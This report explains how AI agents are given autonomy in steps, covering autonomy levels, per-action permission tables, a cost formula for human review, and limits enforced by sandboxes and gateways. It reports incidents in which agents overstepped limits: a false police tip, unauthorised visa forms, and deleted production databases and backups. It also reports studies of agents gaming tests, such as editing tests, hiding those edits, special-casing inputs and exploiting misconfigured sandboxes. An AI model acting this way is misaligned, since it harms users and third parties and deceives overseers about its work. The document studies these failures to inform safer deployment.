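# Granting AI agents autonomy in steps: reviewable work, staged release and the move to higher-stakes fields

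## What autonomy an agent can be given, and how much it is given now

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. An agent can take the next step itself, whereas a chatbot without tools returns text and a person decides what to do with it. In most current agents, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text, works in a loop. The model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks again until it finishes the task or stops to ask a question. Programmers took up agents early, partly because code is easy to test. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used coding agents.

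An agent's level of autonomy is how much it may do on a given kind of task without a person's approval. Whoever deploys the agent has to set this level, and it can differ from task to task. For example, a company might let an agent edit code freely but forbid it to access the customer database.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop charges some customers a cent too much because its checkout code rounds a discount the wrong way. A developer asks a coding agent to find and fix the error. The agent searches the code for "discount", opens two files and runs the shop's existing tests. Each of these steps is a tool call, a single action that an agent takes through a tool.

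The next step is a command that installs a testing package from the internet. The product shows the developer the command in a permission prompt, which stops the agent until a person approves or refuses that one action. Once the developer approves, the agent installs the package, changes one line of the checkout code, writes a new test that fails on the old line and passes on the new one, and runs everything again. Meanwhile the software logs the inputs, tool calls and results in order. If the fix turns out to be wrong a week later, the developer can use this log, called the trace, to find which files the agent opened and which it never read.

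The agent worked on a separate copy of the code, so none of this has affected the live shop. It submits the change as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that stays apart from the main code until someone accepts it. A second developer reads the changed line and the new test, then accepts, or "merges", the proposal. The pull request, the test results and the trace are all reviewable output, meaning records or products of the agent's work that someone else can check.

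Until the merge, every change to the code was reversible because the developer could easily and fully undo it by deleting the copy. After the new code goes live, the shop can still restore the old line in minutes, but a wrong fix may already have mischarged thousands of people, and refunds won't resolve every complaint. The release has greater reach than the edit, meaning that one mistaken action can affect more systems, records or people. Engineers call this reach the "blast radius".

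Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, each consisting of one message from the person and the work that followed it. Each message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. A developer who had to approve every action would face roughly forty prompts in a typical session. Removing those prompts would give the agent more autonomy without changing the model or its tools.

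### Capability, autonomy and the five levels

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its autonomy is what its deployer allows it to do without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can have high autonomy if it works through thousands of sums unwatched, while a far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

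Their scale has five levels, each named for the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | How the user steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Directs everything and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan together and work in parallel | Edits the plan and can take over any task |
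| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches, asking for preferences and expertise | Comments, requests changes or pauses the agent, perhaps with no way to take over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves, refuses, or supplies something missing such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | The agent plans, decides and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

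To show that the levels don't depend on the model, Feng and colleagues take one agent through all five with the same request, for a research report on generative AI use in the United States. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search queries and completes lines of code. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan, rewrites it when the user objects, and checks its references with the user as it works. At level 4, it displays the plan without asking for comments and returns to the user only for a login or final approval of the format. At level 5, the user receives a finished report. The bug fix in the shop is at about level 4, since the developer only approved one command between the request and the pull request.

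Feng and colleagues match the level of autonomy to the task rather than treating higher levels as better. They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where a wrong one does little harm. They warn that at level 4 an approver who has stopped paying attention may approve anything. They suggest that the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are sealed environments, where mistakes can't get out, and tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse.

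The essay also proposes a way to find an agent's level by experiment. Testers set a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the mark, it counts as level 5. If it fails, they repeat the tasks with a person who may only approve or refuse, then with one who also gives advice, and so on down the scale until the agent passes. The test is sensible, but it measures the least help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to permission. A cautious hospital may still deploy an agent at level 2 even if it passes alone. Finding the level in use requires watching how people work with agents.

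### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is an attempt to measure how much autonomy agents are given now, using two kinds of data. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. Its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own software, covers thousands of different uses, but there Anthropic sees only individual tool calls and can't reliably join them into sessions. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying records by hand, so they had Claude classify them and checked its answers against internal data where possible.

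Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn, from the moment the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over the period, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled. Anthropic suggests that the new users changed the mix of turns, and that people returning from the holidays moved from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Turn length is a rough proxy for autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner without being less autonomous.

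People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise the agent, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting it run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

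That reading is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may just be people taking time to change the default. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. The right-hand end of the curve therefore shows heavy users who stayed, and mostly leaves out people who tried the agent and didn't trust it.

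The agent's own pauses were a large part of the supervision. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped itself more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops), and 11% of its stops were requests for approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The study doesn't establish whether the agent paused at the right moments.

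The API data came from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Of these, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. The 73% is best taken as an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, but was nearly always right when it labeled them as having none. Human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

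The 0.8% is a negligible share, but it comes to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to long coding jobs, which make hundreds of small file edits, than to deployments that finish their work in two calls. The groups of actions that Claude rated riskiest included retrieving patients' medical records and moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory, though Anthropic can't tell which actions were real and which were simulations or security tests.

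### What has changed since February

Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August, new sessions on its individual and team plans would by default have an automated check review each action instead of asking a person to approve it. In late October the company said most of its other Claude apps would follow. Even before the switch, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The February figures on auto-approval recorded people opting out of prompts, but a repeat of the study today would not measure the same choice, because new users now get that independence without choosing it. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

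Anthropic's June study of 400,000 sessions measured who makes the decisions, which is arguably a better indicator of autonomy than how long a turn lasts. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). People who knew more about the task handed over more of it. Each message from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. The study excluded non-interactive use, where agents run with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, so the averages cover only the better-supervised part.

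Agents already do much more inside AI companies. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August its research staff were running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that companies regularly publish how much of their AI research AI does and how well people oversee the agents involved. Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, according to Dunya News's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Many people at these companies build agents for a living, so their use of agents is a poor guide to how an insurance office would use them.

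### How far to go

Anthropic concludes from its February data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Others would dispute this, but Anthropic gives three reasons. First, the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so something other than capability must have been limiting them. Second, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Third, METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, but hardly any Claude Code turns lasted even one hour.

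The staff figures carry the most weight because they include an outcome. The smooth growth shows that people had been granting less autonomy than they later did, but not whether the extra minutes produced good work. The METR comparison is weaker than it looks, because five hours is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs, and METR's tasks have no real-world consequences. More important, the estimate is for a 50% success rate, and it is reasonable to leave an agent that fails half the time alone only where failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Agents have since become more capable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. But OpenAI found that over half of its researchers' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Some of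 those interventions were surely unnecessary, but a good part of the agent's apparent success on long tasks still seems to be due to the person steering it.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, argue that risk to people rises with every bit of control a user gives up. They collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, news reports and research papers, sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and assessed how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, mainly usefulness and efficiency, but so do errors, which compound over many steps, and breaches of privacy and security.

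The strongest argument in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" is that an agent that writes and runs its own code can take dangerous actions nobody foresaw. When developers write all the code an agent can run, they can block such actions in advance, for instance by preventing contact with outside parties. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and it took people comparing separate systems to find the error. It sees "no clear benefit of fully autonomous AI agents" and favours semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control. It argues that people should also keep some control over any AI with general human-level ability, even though some hope such an AI could help with hunger or climate change.

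The paper discusses kinds of risk without measuring how often any of them occurs, so it can't be used to estimate how much risk a given step up in autonomy adds. Its argument also depends on what counts as a fully autonomous agent, which it defines in two ways. In the text, such an agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". The paper's table of levels omits that condition and puts any system that creates and executes new code at the top. By the table, the agent that fixed the shop's rounding error was fully autonomous because it wrote and ran a test, even though one person had to approve an installation and another had to accept the result. Those two approvals kept it below level 5 on the scale of Feng and colleagues. Coding agents of that sort are now common, and the paper's objection remains convincing mainly for agents that could get past the limits people set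 for them.

Read that way, the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Anthropic isn't asking for agents that nobody can stop, and Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable override systems, not human approval of every command. They disagree about the burden of proof. Anthropic, which sells agents, opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that these add friction without necessarily adding safety. It cares more about whether a person is in a position to monitor and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues would require each transfer of control to be justified first. Both positions depend on people paying attention when they need to intervene, and neither paper tests whether they do.

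Businesses seem to have grown more cautious during 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said their organisations already let some changes go into production on automated checks alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% between the two surveys.

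The 56% is based on only about 118 people, because it leaves out the 16% of August's 140 respondents whose organisations have no autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, a different group each month. August also had more respondents with the final say over AI purchases, 53% against 44%, but that doesn't explain the fall, since the figure within that group dropped from 88% to 61%. A fall of this size probably reflects some real change of mind among the kind of people who answer such surveys. Still, one month is a short time for companies to change their plans, and the figure could easily go back up in a third survey.

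Respondents had a recent reason for caution. Among those whose organisations test agents and other language-model features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed the internal tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. The 56% combines the 24% who were still building towards unreviewed changes with the 32% who already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or kinds of change.

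## Choosing which actions an agent may take alone

A company that wants an agent to make low-risk changes without review has to decide which changes are low-risk. It can start by listing everything the agent can do, then rate each action and set a level of autonomy for it. The list should be based on the agent's tools and credentials rather than its job description, because an agent deployed to fix code may also have access to the customer database.

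Four ratings cover most of what matters. Two of them, reversibility and reach, explain why releasing the shop's bug fix was riskier than editing the code. A third is ease of checking, meaning whether a person or a program can tell quickly and with little effort that the result is right. A test can show that a discount rounds correctly, for example, but not that a new function name is clearer than the old one.

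The remaining rating is how long it takes someone to notice a mistake. Customers report a crashed checkout page within minutes, but they may not notice a one-cent overcharge for months. Delay also makes other ratings worse. If the shop keeps its backups for 30 days, a wrong deletion that nobody notices until day 31 is permanent.

If the online shop's agent had a few more tools than it needed for the rounding error, the list might look like this, with illustrative ratings.

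| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Easy to check? | Time until a mistake shows | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy | Yes | One copy | Yes, with tests | Minutes | Alone |
| Open a pull request | Yes | A reviewer's time | Yes | Hours | Alone |
| Refund one order, up to $20 | Rarely | One customer | Yes, against the order | Days | Alone, with a daily cap |
| Release new checkout code | The code, yes; wrong charges, only partly | Every buyer | Partly | Minutes to months | After approval |
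| Email all customers | No | Every customer | Yes, by reading it first | Minutes | After approval |
| Delete old customer records | Only from a backup | Every record | No | Weeks or months | Never |

The refund is irreversible in practice, but the shop can afford to lose $20, and the cap stops many small mistakes from adding up. An email to all customers is just as hard to take back, so a rule based on reversibility alone would treat it like the refund, even though a wrong email would do far more damage.

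Published schemes usually use only two ratings. Yoon (2026), in *How much can you delegate to agents?*, a guide from the software company PostHog, asks whether the work is easy to check and whether a mistake is easy to undo. If both answers are yes, the agent can run by itself. If the work is easy to check but mistakes are hard to undo, the agent does the work, and a final safety check takes place before the merge. If the work is hard to check but mistakes are easy to undo, a person judges the agent's drafts. If the work is hard to check and mistakes are hard to undo, the agent only assists.

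Yoon describes an engineer who rewrote PostHog's parser, the program that interprets database queries. He barely read the new code, because another program could check the results. But every query at the company passes through the parser, so the new version first ran in production without affecting results, then replaced the old one in stages. Another engineer had to change an assumption built into all of the company's feature flags, the switches that turn a feature on for some users. He made the risky core change by hand and had agents add the new logic to the company's software development kits for other programming languages. Splitting a task this way often lets agents do more of the work than choosing one level of autonomy for the whole task.

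The two-question version is easier to remember and is probably enough for most code. However, it treats reach as part of how hard an action is to undo instead of rating it separately, and it leaves out delay. Outside software, the ratings for reach and delay often decide whether an agent may act alone.

### Why the level belongs to the action

No single level of trust suits an agent that can both read a log file and delete a database. Even a separate permission for each tool can be too coarse. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many computers. One of their tools sets how many copies of a service are running. Raising the number from three to five is routine, but setting it to zero shuts the service down. A permission therefore has to cover what the agent passes to the tool as well as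 which tool it picks.

Yoon goes further and writes that the right amount of delegation has "nothing to do with the model", which is too strong. A better model makes fewer mistakes, and this matters for any action where mistakes are tolerable but annoying. But it doesn't reduce the damage done by a given mistake, such as wrongly deleting a database.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a framework written for use inside the oil company ExxonMobil. An assessment of what an agent is capable of sets only the upper limit on its autonomy. The company then decides how much to allow within that limit, based on possible impact, reversibility and who would answer for a failure. They compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do something but still need approval first. They also point out that reversibility depends on the setting. An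 agent can undo a change it commits to a code repository, but it can't take back control commands it sends to a chemical process.

Their framework assigns one level to a whole application. That suits a corporate review board, which must approve or refuse a project, but it is awkward for an agent with mixed duties. Applied strictly, the framework would require the shop to treat its agent's code edits as cautiously as its emails to customers. Its middle level softens this by allowing an agent's actions if a person approves them, if they are reversible, or if some other measure limits the damage.

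### A permission table

The table below restates in plain words one from Podala Narasimha's paper, which sorts actions by kind and by where they happen. Development is where programmers try things out, and staging is a rehearsal copy of the live production system.

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Propose (a pull request or a dry run) | Alone | Alone | Alone, but a person reviews and merges the pull request |
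| Change | Alone | Alone, with a notice to people | After approval |
| Delete | After approval | After approval | Refused |

The "propose" row is important because it makes direct changes the exception, which keeps the number of approvals down. For every tool that changes something directly, Podala Narasimha recommends a companion tool that only proposes the change. The agent can then prepare a repair overnight without permission, and people can read the proposal, accept it and later reverse the change.

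*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of the customer guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives similar advice. Low-risk reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead while an operator is informed, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS also recommends that if the reviewer is away, the request should pass to someone else or fall back to a safe default after a set time, because otherwise the agent stalls indefinitely.

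Neither source measured whether its scheme prevents harm. Podala Narasimha states that the paper reports no attack-success or cost figures, and AWS sells the products it recommends. The table is a sound default for running servers, but its top row, on reading, needs care in other fields. Reading can do harm even though it changes nothing, because an operator who has seen a patient's file cannot un-see it. The text an agent reads may also contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Podala Narasimha's design therefore strips passwords and personal data from logs before the agent reads them. Without that step, a hospital that copied the table would let the agent freely read the records the hospital most needs to protect.

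### When prior review pays

The tables leave open many actions that are neither trivial nor disastrous, and a simple calculation helps with these. Let p be the probability that the agent's action contains an error, H the loss if the error goes uncorrected, d the probability that a reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the review, including the delay to the work.

Without review, the expected loss per action is p × H. With review, the deployer pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × H. Review is the cheaper choice when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

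p × d × H > c

The left side is the loss that review prevents on average. Two illustrative cases show how widely it can vary.

| | Small code fix | Production data migration |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss if the error stands (H) | $400 | $200,000 |
| Chance that review catches it (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss prevented per review (p × d × H) | $10 | $1,000 |
| Cost of review (c) | $30 | $30 |
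| Does review pay? | No | Yes |

Reviewing a thousand small fixes would cost $30,000 and prevent $10,000 in losses. The migration, which moves live data into a new structure, is five times less likely to go wrong but is still worth reviewing, even if a careful review took most of a day and cost $900.

The inputs are guesses, so it helps to check how far off they could be without changing the decision. With the other numbers fixed, reviewing the small fix becomes worthwhile only when the error rate passes 15%. For the migration, the threshold is 0.03%. A team that doesn't know whether its agent fails 1% or 4% of the time can still decide to skip review for the small fix and require it for the migration.

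Review may not be enough even when the result is positive. The reviewer in the example misses half of the errors, so each reviewed migration still carries an expected loss of $1,000. Suppose the team also takes a backup and confirms that it can be restored, which cuts the loss from a bad migration to $5,000. The expected loss without review then falls from $2,000 to $50, and a review would prevent only $25 of that, less than it costs. Making an action reversible, where possible, usually helps more than adding a reviewer.

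The calculation fails in several situations, including when p is unknown. A new kind of task has no record, and a short record without errors is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate on migrations is below 0.03%, a company would need about 10,000 migrations in a row without an error, and few companies will ever run that many. An attacker can also raise p at will by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Podala Narasimha proposes designing as if the attacker already controls the agent, which amounts to setting p to 1 and considering only how large H can get.

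Very large losses cause a different problem for the formula, which gives a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion dollars the same weight as a certain loss of $1,000. Averages are a fair guide for someone who repeats a gamble many times and survives each loss, but a bankrupt company has no later years over which to average the result. If an error could end the company or kill someone, it is more sensible to remove the agent's ability to take the action, or to redesign the task, than to calculate whether a $30 review is worthwhile.

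The formula also tends to leave out harm to other people. A deployer estimating H will naturally count its own refunds, repairs and lost sales. If most of the harm falls on a customer or a stranger, H looks small and the action looks safe to leave unreviewed. The deployer can try to put a price on that harm, but the people who would bear it haven't agreed to the tradeoff. The Philadelphia police incident, described below, is an example.

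### Enforcing limits outside the model

A permission table has no effect until something enforces it. Writing the rules into the agent's prompt, the instructions it receives at the start, is the easiest method but also the weakest. A model receives both its instructions and everything it reads while working as text, and, as Podala Narasimha puts it, "does not reliably distinguish instructions from data". Even without an attacker, the model may misread a rule or meet a case that the rule's writer forgot. Prompt rules are still worth writing because they take little effort and make mistakes rarer, but a limit enforced by other software holds even when the model misunderstands its instructions.

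The most common such limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can run code without affecting anything outside it. In Podala Narasimha's design, the sandbox has no passwords or keys, usually has no internet connection, and lasts only one session. Any destructive script the agent writes there destroys only a temporary copy.

An agent needs credentials to work on real systems. These are the keys and passwords that prove a program may do something. A narrow credential gives access only to what the task requires and expires soon after. For example, an agent that diagnoses faults can have a credential that lets it read logs but not change anything. When an agent works on a person's behalf, its permissions should also not exceed that person's, so that a junior employee can't use it to reach files closed to junior employees. Better still, separate software can hold the credential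 and make requests for the agent, so that the agent never sees the credential and can't leak or misuse it.

Caps limit the damage from actions that are acceptable once but harmful in bulk. They can apply to spending, the number of tool calls, or the number of changes in an hour. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that repeatedly restarts a failing service when the real fault is in a database, making things worse each time. A circuit breaker is a rule that stops this loop by halting the agent after repeated failed repairs to the same thing and calling a person. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they can happen without an attacker. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper gives no incident counts to support the claim.

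Some actions should be banned outright. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, inspects every request and refuses any that would reduce a service to zero copies. Kubernetes also enforces this rule, in case the gateway is misconfigured. The gateway holds requests that need approval. Each approval covers one exact request and then expires, so approval to restart one service can't be used to restart another. Some deployers also evaluate each action automatically before it runs.

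All of this takes work and can still fail. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search through records of the company's recent internal tests. The search found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox software, but it found several sandboxes that staff had set up wrongly, and models had used the gaps. None of this compromised a system outside the sandbox. Rules also don't ensure that a permitted action is wise. A gateway will let through a restart that the table allows, even if restarting is the wrong remedy.

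### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories, including the submission of sensitive forms, and judged that the actions had "minimal real-world impact".

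In the best-known case, an automated test told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and filled in the form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to remember "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

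The prompt prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Its writer had evidently thought about harm and still missed a case that seems obvious in hindsight.

The test lacked a limit on the model's web connection. It could have run on saved copies of web pages, or through software that let the model read pages but blocked everything it tried to send. Either would have stopped the tip without anyone having to foresee it. A longer list of forbidden acts would also have helped with this form, but perhaps not with the next action nobody expected.

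The case also rates badly on delay. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, and that they called the delay "unacceptable". They then found that the tip had gone to spam and was never passed on for investigation, which was good luck rather than an Anthropic safeguard. By the formula, a false tip would have done the company almost no harm on the day, while the possible harm fell on detectives and a grieving family.

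Anthropic also disclosed that a model had submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped just before that step. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies these as 20 incomplete visa applications, which reached the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load. Anthropic hasn't named the organisations involved, so the evidence for this account is weaker. If Cross is right, the test needed a sandbox that couldn't reach the live site, and it should have ended when the practice page failed.

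Fortune quotes Anthropic's explanation for most of the behaviour it reported: when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Limits that exist only in a prompt are especially vulnerable to this, since an agent is most likely to stray from them when they keep it from finishing a task. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this rarer. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour, a safeguard that works even if the training change fails.

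### Deleted production data

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup, along with the backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, said the company lost three months of customer data in nine seconds (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Numerama). The agent was running in Cursor, a coding tool, on a Claude Opus model. It was doing a routine task when it found a key in the company's code that gave it access to the database (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*).

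Most public information about the case traces back to Crane, who had an interest in blaming the products he used, including Cursor and Claude. Many people online blamed him instead. The missing limits matter more here than who was at fault, and they are fairly clear from either side's account. The agent was free to read files containing a key that could delete production data. No rule blocked the deletion or required approval for it. The agent could delete the backups as well as the original data.

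Nine seconds is also too short for anyone to step in, so only a limit set beforehand could have saved the data. Experienced users let an agent run and interrupt it when it goes wrong. This can work well for an hour of edits, but it does not protect against a single fast, irreversible command.

A similar loss followed in July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production system for a test system and destroyed its database, and that backups restored only part of the data. Antipov attributes the loss to unrestricted access rights. The incident shows that a permission table with separate columns for development and production depends on something other than the agent to determine which column applies. Separate credentials do this, because a key for the test system doesn't open the production system, even if the agent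 confuses the two.

A smaller case in September, on one developer's own computer, offers the clearest comparison between an instruction and an enforced limit. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) recounts that the developer asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent was cleaning up a test area containing 614 folders that were actually pointers to the originals. It followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history the developer would have needed to recover them.

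The account comes from the developer's own Reddit post, since removed, so outsiders can't check the details. If they are accurate, the instruction was clear and covered exactly the harm that occurred. The agent apparently failed to recognise which files it was deleting, rather than choosing to ignore the instruction. Ten good results were weak evidence of reliability, since even an agent that failed one time in five would have about an 11% chance of producing them. Read-only access to the originals would have blocked the deletion, even if the agent had been just as confused about the folders.

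## Making the agent's work reviewable

Narrow credentials and read-only files limit the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to check whether its permitted work is good. In the formula for when review is worthwhile, a better handover from the agent lowers the cost of a review (c) and raises the chance that it catches an error (d). A reviewer who receives 2,000 changed lines and the message "fixed the discount bug" may spend an afternoon on them and still miss a mistake.

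### Plans and code differences

A plan lists what the agent intends to do and is the easiest place to catch a misunderstanding. If the online shop's agent plans to change the rounding of every price when only the discount is wrong, the developer can correct one sentence instead of a hundred lines of code. But the agent may drop or add steps once it runs into trouble, so an approved plan is not evidence of what the agent did.

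A code diff shows every line that a change adds or removes. Version-control software computes it from the files, so it doesn't depend on the agent's description of its work. The diff doesn't show how the program behaves when it runs, or which unchanged code relies on the changed lines. If the shop calculates sales tax from the discounted price, the rounding fix may affect the tax even if its diff contains nothing about tax.

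A diff also compares only the starting and final files. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited a test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original, leaving no sign of the edit in the final files.

### Test results

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected answer in the cases the test covers. The shop's new test might cover a 15% discount on one item but not two discounts used together. If the agent also wrote the test, the expected answer may be wrong. For example, an agent that misunderstands the rounding rule can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the test will pass.

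Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing real vulnerabilities. The agent passed the functional tests on 59.8% of tasks but the security tests on only 19.0%. On at least 40% of the tasks, then, its code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and a team running only functional tests would have missed the problem.

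Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of tasks for comparing models, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests required details missing from the instructions, and others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. The tasks came from the history of real code projects, so many companies' own tests probably have similar faults.

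*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a good test report can overstate the quality of an agent's work. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see the first set, which checked features one at a time. The second set was hidden and combined the same features, as real users would. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query.

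The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the test score instead of the user's goal. That seems too broad. The lookup table is clearly a cheat, but two features that don't work together may just be poor engineering. Both are equally misleading, though, to a reviewer who sees only the test report.

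### Agents that game the tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates deliberate gaming by changing the tests for existing tasks to contradict the written specification. Agents are told to follow the specification, so they can pass only by cheating. When the tests contained one wrong expected value, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time on tasks from real projects with many files, and 2.9% of the time on short, self-contained problems.

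Some agents edited the tests. Others special-cased them by writing code that returns the expected answer only for the exact input in the test. A few built objects that counted as equal to anything the test compared them with.

Newer models still do this. In November 2026, Ghosh gave three Claude models impossible versions of short problems. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), always by special-casing, while Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Both studies also tried ways to reduce this behavior.

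| Change | Model and tasks | Gaming before | Gaming after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Similar instruction | GPT-5, multi-file projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Let the agent end the task by flagging it for a person | GPT-5, multi-file projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
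| Add "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5, short problems | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| Add "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | Sonnet 5.5, short problems | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

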